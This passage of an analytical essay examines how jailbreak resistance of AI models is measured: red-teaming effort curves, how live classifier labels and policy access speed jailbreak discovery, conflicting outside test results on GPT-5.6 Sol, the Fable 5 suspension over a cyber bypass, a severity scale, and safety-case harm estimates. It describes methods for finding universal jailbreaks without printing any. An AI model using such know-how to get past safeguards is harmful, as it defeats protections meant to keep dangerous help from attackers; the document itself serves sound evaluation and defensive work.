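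Both fixes appear completely successful when red-teaming uses 1,000 computing hours, but at 100,000 hours the narrow fix makes almost no difference. The broad improvement increases the hours needed to reach a 10% attack success rate a hundredfold, which is closer to OpenAI's stated aim of ensuring that universal jailbreaks take substantial resources to find.

The tasks used to measure success should also be separate from those used to choose the best attack. Suppose a search finds 100 jailbreaks that each work on 5% of tasks, and tests each one on 50 tasks. The best will typically appear to work on about 14% through luck alone. Testing it again on new tasks removes this error.

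OpenAI ran multi-turn tests of GPT-6 Astra using held-out attackers quite different from those used in training, and plotted the model's success against the number of attempts. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help on any attempt, so the test becomes harder as the number of attempts grows. Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI ran these tests without Astra's runtime safeguards, so the results don't show how much harder the complete system is to break.

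The number of attempts and the amount of computing also measure different burdens on an attacker. An attacker can plan for hours on private machines without OpenAI noticing, but every attempt on the live service gives OpenAI another chance to detect the account. Ten carefully planned attempts might therefore take more computing than 1,000 careless ones and still carry less risk of a ban. Plotting success against both measures would show whether a safeguard forces attackers to make more attempts, use more computing, or both. Each curve would also need the false positive rate for the same safeguard.

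## Testing by outside organisations

In the campaigns described so far, the developer chose the target, the grader and the rule for success. Outside organisations also test safeguards, and in the summer of 2026 two of them got seemingly conflicting results on GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, found no universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing. The two organisations had different access to the system and tried different kinds of attack.

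### Levels of access

Some outside testers have only an ordinary account. Others have grey-box access, which adds some inside information, such as the wording of the policy or the labels that classifiers give each attempt. The table shows how access affects what a result means.

| Access | What the tester can see | If the tester finds a jailbreak | If the tester finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Answers and block notices | Customers could find it too | Weak evidence about more skilled or patient attackers |
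| Live classifier labels | Also which check flagged an attempt | The weakness is real, but customers may take much longer to find it | Stronger evidence, because the tester could see what to change |
| Policy wording and the monitor's reasoning | Also the rules and how the monitor applied them | As above, with a larger advantage over customers | Stronger still |
| Copy of the model and its classifiers | Everything, including activations | Little about customers of a closed service | The strongest evidence |

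Live labels help because they let a tester work on one check at a time. Suppose an attack has to get past four checks, and only one of ten wordings works for each. A tester who learns only whether the whole attack succeeded needs about 5,000 attempts on average to find the right combination out of 10,000, while one who sees the result of each check needs about 22. The real advantage is probably smaller, since ordinary users also get some clues about what went wrong.

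### The private testers of GPT-5.6

Four private red-teaming organisations began testing GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before its release. OpenAI gave them a connection that behaved like the product but also showed live classifier labels and the chain of thought of the safety reasoner, the model that makes the second check. The organisations used human experts and automated tools. All four had worked with OpenAI on earlier launches, so they knew its policies and could build on their earlier attacks.

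The testers looked mainly for universal jailbreaks. If an attack met OpenAI's first criterion, OpenAI assessed it on longer benchmarks, including CyberGym, because the company considered jailbreaks that work throughout a long task the most important to block.

OpenAI changed its policies and safeguards as the reports came in, and says it mitigated all the findings before launch. It does not name the organisations, or say how many jailbreaks they found or how long the organisations had to attack the final version. Like the 0% result for the best automated jailbreak, fixing every reported attack provides little evidence about unreported ones.

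### UK AISI's results

UK AISI could see the exact policy wording, the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the live labels. It tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI changed the system in response to the jailbreaks UK AISI reported.

In every round of testing up to the launch, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits. They did not appear to lower the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks.

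OpenAI is more cautious about these findings than about those of the private testers. It says it has worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks, and that UK AISI expects further red-teaming to find similar ones. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the problem, since the safeguards that failed were its own.

The institute had a similar result with the previous model, GPT-5.5. It developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented the institute from verifying the final fix.

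Safeguards may still be improving despite these results. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, one of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of request. But the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

### Weak safeguards or well-informed testers?

UK AISI's results suggest that GPT-5.6's safeguards were weak against experts. The institute kept finding new jailbreaks after OpenAI responded to the earlier ones. Its jailbreaks also worked over long tasks, which give a safeguard many chances to intervene.

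However, the testers could read the policy and the monitor's reasoning, which real attackers cannot, so they did not have to guess why an attempt failed. OpenAI says that inside access also made it easier for its own staff to find jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra, but it does not estimate how much easier.

Both explanations could be right. Suppose searching from an ordinary account takes 100 times as long. A jailbreak that took the institute six hours would then take 600 hours, or just under four weeks for four people working full time. That would deter most individuals, but a well-funded group could manage it if it avoided detection for that long.

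An experiment could measure the effect of access. The organiser would randomly assign equally skilled teams to ordinary or grey-box access, give them the same version of the system, and record how long each team took to find a universal jailbreak. If the typical times were six hours with inside information and ten without, the safeguards would be weak against experts regardless of access. If they were six hours with it and 1,000 without, the inside information would explain most of the institute's success. Each team would get only one kind of access, because a team that had already read the policy would still know it when trying an ordinary account.

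The time needed to find a jailbreak in each round would also help show how general OpenAI's fixes were. If it had risen from, say, four hours to 40 and then to 400, the fixes would seem to be removing general weaknesses. If it had stayed at four hours, they would probably be stopping only the reported attacks. OpenAI says the jailbreaks often took hours but does not give times by round.

Running the institute's jailbreaks from ordinary accounts would show whether the attacks work on the live service and whether account monitoring detects them, but not how long an outsider would take to discover them. Jailbreaks found independently by ordinary users would be better evidence of that. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks, though this may be one of the institute's own findings.

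### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI needed no special access for its July 2026 leaderboard because it tested the models through the ordinary API. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI built attacks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. It then tried all 1,500 on each model.

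The attacks carried 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed, and half were less technical but plainly harmful. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

To save money, FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from that domain if it succeeded on fewer than four. It tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and then on the full set. This screening probably removed few universal jailbreaks, since an attack that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage.

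| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

More than three-quarters of the expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, even though the red-teamer had not tailored them to any model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in Grok for cybersecurity alone at $24. FAR.AI warns that an attacker who can switch between models needs only one with weak safeguards.

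The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would spend. The number of jailbreaks explains only part of the more than hundredfold gap in cost. Finding none in 1,000 random attacks gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the success rate. Grok's rate of 6.3% is about 21 times that bound, and Gemini's 1.8% is six times it. The rest of the gap probably reflects differences in what each model costs to test and FAR.AI's correction for attacks that resemble one another.

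A rate of 0.3% would still mean 300,000 working attacks among 100 million combinations. The true number for Fable 5 and Sol may be far lower, or zero, but a sample of 1,000 cannot establish that.

The automatic grader makes FAR.AI's rule stricter than it looks. When staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the grader had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If it missed successes at that rate on every request, an attack that worked on all 72 would appear to work on about 55, barely above the 54 required. In biology, where the grader missed 33% of successes, the same attack would appear to work on about 48 and would usually fall short.

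The expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 may be safer in biology, or some of its jailbreaks may have fallen just below the threshold. Grading errors are unlikely to explain the large difference between the two stronger models and the two weaker ones. Timm and colleagues found that the grader's error rates did not vary enough between models to change the comparison, although they checked only answers from earlier Claude, GPT and Grok models.

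The test conditions also varied slightly. FAR.AI tested Gemini in the week of 29 June and the other three models in the week of 13 July. It first screened Fable 5 and Sol at medium reasoning, and Gemini and Grok at high reasoning. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting should have made Fable 5 and Sol, the two stronger models, easier to break.

Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. This is plausible, but the test treated each service as a single system, so it cannot separate the effect of the runtime safeguards from that of refusal training.

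### Passing one test and failing the other

The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol are compatible because FAR.AI measured how often a fixed set of attacks worked, while UK AISI searched for any attack that would work. If one combination in a million is a universal jailbreak, 1,500 randomly chosen combinations have about a 0.15% chance of including one. An expert who learns from each failure can concentrate on promising combinations and may find one in an afternoon.

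FAR.AI fixed all its attacks in advance, including any follow-up messages. It excluded methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model's answers because they would have cost too much to run on so many attacks and requests. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

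FAR.AI also used different tasks from UK AISI. It sent chat requests and graded the text of the answers, but did not let the models use tools or work through long tasks, whereas some of UK AISI's jailbreaks worked on tasks of that kind. A safeguard might reliably detect a request for malware but miss a harmful purpose spread over hundreds of ordinary programming steps.

Changing the format of a test can raise the measured attack success rate for one model and lower it for another. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) reports that multi-turn attacks had a success rate 55.25 percentage points higher than single prompts against Gemini 3 Pro, but 34.74 points lower against Nova Lite.

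Timing may also have contributed. UK AISI tested versions of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI was still changing, while FAR.AI tested Sol shortly after its release, by which time OpenAI had worked on the reported jailbreaks. Timing is unlikely to be the main reason, because UK AISI kept finding new jailbreaks and expected more.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 either, although UK AISI had needed only six hours to find one. FAR.AI's test therefore seems good at identifying models that fail against widely known techniques. Passing it is much weaker evidence that a model can resist experts who develop an attack for that particular system.

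### Outside tests of later models

OpenAI again used four private organisations to test GPT-6 Astra. This time, they found no jailbreak that met the criteria for success. To succeed, an attack had to obtain help that OpenAI's policies block, and OpenAI then assessed how much of the model's ability remained. For cybersecurity, OpenAI tried attacks on a small part of ExploitBench before running the full benchmark.

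This looks like a clear improvement on GPT-5.6, but the testers may not have had the same access. Astra's testers received feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards, but OpenAI does not mention giving them the safety reasoner's chain of thought, which GPT-5.6's testers had. If Astra's testers did not have it, their task was harder, which could explain part of the improvement.

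OpenAI's account of jailbreak testing for Astra includes no test by UK AISI, which is the more important gap. The institute had broken the safeguards of both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so it would be much better evidence of progress if the same team, with the same access, failed to break Astra's. SecureBio's BioTIER test does not fill this gap, because it measured refusals on a set of requests.

F5 Labs, part of a company that sells security products, ranks a wider range of models each month. *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026) reports that in August, Claude Fable 5 entered F5 Labs' security ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom. FAR.AI ordered the two the same way. A later ranking, in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, puts Grok 4.7 third at 93.31, behind Claude Sonnet 5 at 98.00 and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 94.61.

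Grok's rise suggests that a developer can improve its results quickly. But F5's ranking covers jailbreaks in general, so it does not show whether Grok 4.7 would resist the jailbreaks for weapons and hacking requests that worked against Grok 4.5. Testing Grok 4.7 with the July method would show this, and FAR.AI has promised to update its leaderboard as new models appear.

### Who pays, who chooses the scope and who may publish

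Outside testers can still depend on the developer. OpenAI's private testers return for launch after launch, which helps them learn the policies and refine their attacks but could also make them reluctant to embarrass a regular client. OpenAI has not published the payment terms or said whether the testers may report their results themselves, so readers have only OpenAI's account of the findings.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is publicly funded, so it does not rely on fees from the companies it tests. It still needs their cooperation to see policies, labels and the monitor's reasoning, and a company that disliked the results could presumably offer less access next time. AISI also works with developers other than OpenAI, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

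The developer can also influence the scope of a test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the universal jailbreak in the GPT-5.5 test worked on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had provided. Using the developer's queries ensures that every success breaks the developer's own policy, but it cannot reveal harms that the policy overlooks. A set with half the queries from the developer and half from the outside testers would test for both policy violations and overlooked harms.

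In a statement on outside cyber evaluations, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, assesses requests for lowered safeguards or internet access, and sets rules for stopping a test. These rules are meant to prevent accidents, but they also give the company more say over what outsiders can examine. Publishing the agreed scope with the results would let readers see what the testers were not allowed to try.

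FAR.AI had more freedom because anyone can buy ordinary API access. It chose the models, requests and threshold itself, and it published results that embarrassed two large companies. It also gave the developers an unredacted copy before publication so they could correct factual errors and improve their safeguards.

The two companies that came out best, OpenAI and Anthropic, had worked with FAR.AI before. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), a FAR.AI newsletter, reports that FAR.AI found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then worked with the companies to mitigate them. Both companies may therefore have already fixed weaknesses to the kinds of attack that FAR.AI favours. Those fixes would be real improvements, but they could make the companies' lead look larger than it would if the attacks came from a team they had never worked with.

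Security vendors such as Cisco and F5 have a commercial interest in their findings, since they sell protection against the weaknesses they report. Their results can still be accurate, and outsiders can check them more easily if the vendors publish their methods.

Ratings of safety practices can also reward developers for working with outside testers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied work with external testers. This gives companies a reason to arrange more tests, but the number of testers does not show how much access they had or whether they could publish a bad result.

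Publishing a detailed account of a working jailbreak could help attackers. The public version of FAR.AI's report leaves out operational details, but government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request the full version. This allows specialists who did not take part in the testing to examine the evidence behind the report's counts. OpenAI has not described a similar arrangement for its private testers' findings.

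## Judging how much harm a jailbreak makes possible

FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute counted universal jailbreaks, but jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they help an attacker. A jailbreak might only reveal a software flaw that any scanner would find, or it might let a novice break into a power company. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards was, and the industry had no agreed scale for judging it.

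### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical infrastructure. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic relied on its safeguards to keep the most dangerous of these abilities from the public.

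Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Officials cited in The Executive Brief's news digest *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5* said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on Thursday 11 June. The officials also said they had tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

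On 12 June, the government placed both models under export controls. Tom's Hardware reported that the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to the news site The Record, this was the first known use of export controls to withdraw AI software rather than chips or other hardware.

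The government has made little of its reasoning public. Officials said the model posed security risks and people could bypass its guardrails. CyberScoop reports that Amazon's findings had alarmed the administration. This shows that a safeguard failed, but not how much that would help an attacker. Anthropic called the order "disproportionate".

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the less restricted model, to a set of US organisations, whose identity and purpose are easier to check than those of the general public. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

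### Anthropic's evidence that the bypass was minor

During the suspension, Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic divides jailbreaks into three categories. A minor jailbreak gives the user help that the safeguards block only as a precaution, a narrow harmful one gives a specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal one gives a whole class of dangerous help. Anthropic rated the Amazon bypass minor because it exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models and the work involved was routine for defenders.

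Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it is good evidence about those results but weaker evidence about what else the bypass could have done. If Amazon's researchers tried the bypass on easy targets, weaker models would have matched Fable 5 even if it also worked on hard ones. A better test would use 50 flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models usually miss. If Fable 5 found 40 of them with the bypass and the best weaker model found two, the bypass would be serious. If both found two, Anthropic's classification would be right.

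Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in the answer. It asked an outside expert, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, to assess Amazon's paper. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension. Anthropic reports, without giving the test results, that CAISI's researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which negotiated the models' return, so its view is independent of Anthropic but not of the government's decision.

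### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Like OpenAI's 0% result on CyberGym, this figure measures a fix for one known attack and is weak evidence about others. If the technique still worked 1% of the time and each try were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

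The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic has not said how many more. If the false positive rate rose by 0.1 percentage points, a programmer who made 200 requests a day would get one more mistaken block every five days. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive.

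When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. By Anthropic's own evidence, blocking this technique therefore does little to hinder an attacker who uses it to find such flaws, unless Opus 4.8 has safeguards that also stop it. The new classifier would be more valuable if attackers could have used the bypass to find flaws that are harder to detect, and Anthropic's comparison does not rule that out.

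### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

After the suspension, Anthropic argued that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. In July, it published a draft severity scale, written with feedback from Glasswing partners. In November, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which is very similar to Anthropic's draft. Both cover only jailbreaks for cyberattacks. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

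Under the Forum's framework, judges give a jailbreak four scores, each from 0 to 3. The table explains the lowest and highest scores, based on Tom's Hardware's account.

| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable in cyberattacks as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack |
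| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer the model throughout | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Adding all four gives a total between 0 and 12, which determines a rating from low to critical. A jailbreak with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 1, for example, has a severity of 5, a likelihood of 2 and a total of 7.

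Simply adding the scores would sometimes give absurd results. A jailbreak with no capability gain but full marks on everything else would total 9, the same as one with scores of 3, 3, 2 and 1. Capability gain therefore also sets a ceiling and a floor on how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating. The ceiling keeps a useless jailbreak from being rated high just because it is famous and easy to use, and the floor presumably keeps a very dangerous one from being rated low just because few people can find it.

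Adding scores makes sense if each point represents multiplication by a fixed factor. Expected harm is roughly the harm from one attack times the number of attacks. If each point triples either one, two more points mean nine times the expected harm. Anthropic intends the levels of its own scale to work this way, with each several times more serious than the last. A capability gain of zero needs a separate rule, because multiplying by zero gives zero and such a scale has no place for it. In Anthropic's draft, scoring stops if the gain is zero, and the jailbreak gets the lowest level, "informational".

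Anthropic's draft lets judges raise the calculated level but never lower it. They can raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon. This makes it harder for a developer to understate how serious a finding is, but only if the capability gain was scored fairly.

The two ends of the Forum's capability scale also use different reference points. A score of 0 is based on comparing the jailbroken model with other tools, while a score of 3 is based on comparing it with the same model without safeguards. If an older model is no better at hacking than free software, a jailbreak that unlocks all of its ability would qualify for both scores. The comparison with other tools should take priority, since an attacker gains nothing from such a jailbreak.

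### Scoring the Fable 5 bypass

The scores below are an unofficial illustration based on public facts about Amazon's report. Values between 0 and 3 are rough judgements.

| Score | Lower reading | Higher reading |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models produced the same results | 2, if the technique also works on flaws that weaker models miss |
| Capability scope | 1, because it found several flaws but did only one kind of work | 2, if finding flaws and writing exploits count as different kinds |
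| Ease of deployment | 1, if the researchers' skill was important | 3, if a novice could repeat their prompts |
| Ease of discovery | 1, because specialists found it | 3, because Moussouris later described it in detail |
| Total | 3 | 10 |

On the lower reading, the bypass provided no capability gain, so it gets the bottom rating whatever its other scores. On the higher reading, it is two points short of the maximum. Judges who disagreed only about capability gain could reach opposite conclusions about whether the government should have acted.

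Part of the disagreement is about which tools to include in the comparison. GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, but it has its own safeguards. If it gives this help to anyone who asks, it clearly belongs in the comparison. If an attacker must jailbreak it first, the comparison shows only that two companies' safeguards have the same weakness. Judges must also decide whether to score the results a jailbreak has produced or those it could produce with more effort. Anthropic's evidence mainly concerns results already produced, whereas a government worried about national security would care more about what the jailbreak could produce.

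Ease of discovery can change without any change in the model. Before anyone described the technique, an attacker would have had to find it independently. Afterwards, they could look it up, although the new classifier now blocks it almost every time. A rating therefore needs a date and the version of the safeguards it applies to.

Even if the rating of zero is correct, it is reasonable to worry that a longer search would find worse bypasses, because Amazon's researchers found this one within two days of launch. The framework rates only jailbreaks that people have found, so estimating the danger from undiscovered ones requires evidence about how much effort a search takes and how many attackers would make that effort.

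### From red-teaming effort to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low for a stated use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds for misuse. In an inability case, developers argue that the model cannot give dangerous help at all, while in a control case they accept that it could but argue that the safeguards prevent this. Fable 5 would need a control case because it uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

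*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a control case for a hypothetical developer. The developer's main claim is that its model adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, measured for example in deaths per year. To support this claim, the developer converts red-teaming results into an estimate of harm.

Specialists first write a set of requests that a real attacker would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's). Plotting requests answered against time spent gives a curve for each red-teamer. The red-teamers should be more skilled than the attackers they represent, earn more when they succeed, and own no shares in the developer.

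Banning red-teamers would interrupt the test, so the developer instead adds time to their totals for each ban they would have received. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If that takes 20 hours, a red-teamer who spends 40 hours and would have been banned three times gets a total of 100 hours.

The developer also has to keep one lucky discovery from distorting the curve. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get every answer in an afternoon, but a real attacker spends most of their time on other work and might use only three answers a day. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer update the safeguards after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. The red-teamer must get past each update before continuing.

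The next step is to estimate how much the safeguards slow an attack:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here p is the chance of success after a given time, r is the number of requests the attacker needs answered, Q is the number they can use per day, and E(r) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards. Suppose an attacker needs 90 answers and can use three a day. With an unguarded model, they need 30 days and have, say, a 10% chance of success. If evading the safeguards takes 60 more days, they reach the same 10% chance only after 90 days.

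Whether this delay matters depends on how long attackers will persist. The safeguards prevent most of the added harm if most attackers give up after a month, but mainly postpone it if most would work for a year. Specialists have to estimate attackers' persistence, the number of attempts per year, the harm from each success, and the chance of success without the model.

### A small example

Suppose people attempt some kind of attack 100 times a year, and 2% of attempts succeed without help from the model. If the unguarded model raises the success rate to 10%, it adds eight successful attacks a year.

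Now suppose safeguards deny the help in 90% of attempts. The ten attackers who get it succeed 10% of the time, for an average of one success. The other 90 succeed 2% of the time, for an average of 1.8. The total is 2.8, or 0.8 more than without the model. The general formula is

added successes = attempts × (chance with help − chance without help) × share of attempts that get help

which here is 100 × 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.8. Multiplying by the average harm from a success gives the added harm per year.

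Safeguards that work 90% of the time may not be good enough. If an average of 0.8 additional attacks still succeed each year, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 55%. That risk might be tolerable for break-ins that cost $100,000 each, but not for an engineered pandemic.

The 90% also differs from a classifier's recall because Clymer and colleagues define an attempt as more than two weeks of work, during which an attacker can try thousands of prompts. Safeguards often do worse against such persistence. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, found that protections against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

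Red-teaming results can give a rough estimate of the share of attackers who would find a jailbreak. Anthropic's testers spent 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which gives an upper bound on the discovery rate of about one per 580 hours. If attackers find jailbreaks at that rate and search for 60 hours each, about 10% succeed, which matches the example. At 300 hours each, about 40% find one, and the model adds 3.2 successes instead of 0.8. These figures may be too high for novices, who would probably search less effectively than Anthropic's testers, and could be too low for a skilled and well-funded group.

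### How many people will try

The result is proportional to the number of attempts, which is perhaps the hardest input to estimate. The guarded model adds 0.08 successes a year with ten attempts and eight with 1,000, which is as many as the unguarded model added with 100.

Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts is fixed, but a capable model could encourage more people to try. Suppose attackers succeed 2% of the time without help and 10% of the time with it. If the model's release raises the number of attackers from 100 to 150 and the safeguards deny help to 90% of them, the expected number of successes rises from 2 to 4.2. The 15 attackers who get help account for 1.5 of those successes, and the other 135 account for 2.7. Even if the safeguards denied help to everyone, the 50 new attackers would add one expected success. Bans and reports to the police, however, could discourage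 people from trying.

The example safety case covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer has to argue separately that the model does not add much risk in any other way. That argument is more plausible for biological weapons, where novices are the main concern, than for hacking, where the model might help professionals work faster. The Fable 5 dispute was partly about that kind of help to professionals.

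Errors in the inputs also multiply. If the number of attempts, the increase in the chance of success and the share of attempts that get help were all three times higher, the estimate would be 21.6 added successes instead of 0.8. If all three were three times lower, it would be 0.03. Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and they warn that choosing the most pessimistic value for each input could produce false alarms. The calculation is more reliable for comparing two safeguards on the same language model, because errors in the number of attempts and the harm from each largely cancel out.

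### Shared jailbreaks and slow repairs

The calculation so far assumes that each attacker has to find a jailbreak alone, but a universal jailbreak is easy to copy. If ten attackers find one during the year, and each has a 10% chance of posting it where the others can see it, there is a 65% chance that at least one does.

ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reports that the security firm has continuously seen claims about jailbreaks on hidden forums, though these claims don't prove that the methods work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that some of the building blocks for FAR.AI's successful attacks took about 15 minutes to find with an ordinary web search. Clymer and colleagues propose letting red-teamers search hidden forums and buy jailbreaks there. The developer would also buy any that became cheap enough for a novice to afford.

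Once a jailbreak is public, the harm depends on how long it keeps working. The table continues the example, assuming that everyone who makes an attempt while the jailbreak works gets the full help and that each attack takes little time.

| How long a public jailbreak works | Added successes in the year |
|---|---|
| No public jailbreak | 0.8 |
| One day | 0.8 |
| 18 days | 1.2 |
| One month | 1.4 |
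| Three months | 2.6 |
| All year | 8.0 |

Anthropic trained its new classifier during the 18 days of the Fable 5 controls, when the model was offline and nobody could use the bypass. In the example, keeping the model on sale during a similar repair adds 1.2 successes, a 50% increase over the total without a public jailbreak. Anthropic has since promised to start preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, and is forming a team to monitor reports around the clock.

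Clymer and colleagues allow the developer a month to respond. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak appears suddenly and nobody can fix it, but the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit because attackers need time to use the model's answers. This gives the developer enough time to withdraw the model, but only if attacks are slow. A month is far too long if a jailbroken model can break into a company in an afternoon, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem.

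The month also starts only when the developer learns of the jailbreak. AI Frontiers argues that developers need effective ways for outsiders to report what they find, but an attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret will not use them. The repair must also stop variations on the jailbreak.

### A baseline that rises

In the example, 2% of attempts succeed without the model. That figure will rise as other models improve. If it reaches 6% while attackers using the unguarded model still succeed 10% of the time, the unguarded model will add four successes per 100 attempts instead of eight, and the guarded model will add 0.4 instead of 0.8. The model will seem half as dangerous, but total successes with the guarded model will have risen from 2.8 to 6.4 per 100 attempts.

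Judges using the Forum's framework also measure capability gain against whatever is available at the time, so a jailbreak's rating can fall as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. The lower rating makes sense for a flaw that defenders have had years to fix, but less sense if the baseline rises because other companies have released powerful models with weak safeguards, since defenders may be no better prepared.

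Measuring each model against the others can also hide harm that they cause together. Suppose two companies sell equally capable, unguarded models that together add eight successful attacks a year, and attackers can use either. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would switch to the other and no attacks would be prevented, so each company could correctly say that its own model adds none.

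Attackers do have such a choice, since FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks cheaply in Grok 4.5 but none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If Grok could give the same help, strong safeguards on the other two would barely reduce the total number of successful attacks. Those safeguards would prevent more harm if Fable 5 and Sol could do things that Grok could not. FAR.AI's test does not measure that difference, because it graded whether answers were harmful and did not compare how much each model's answers would improve an attack's chance of success.

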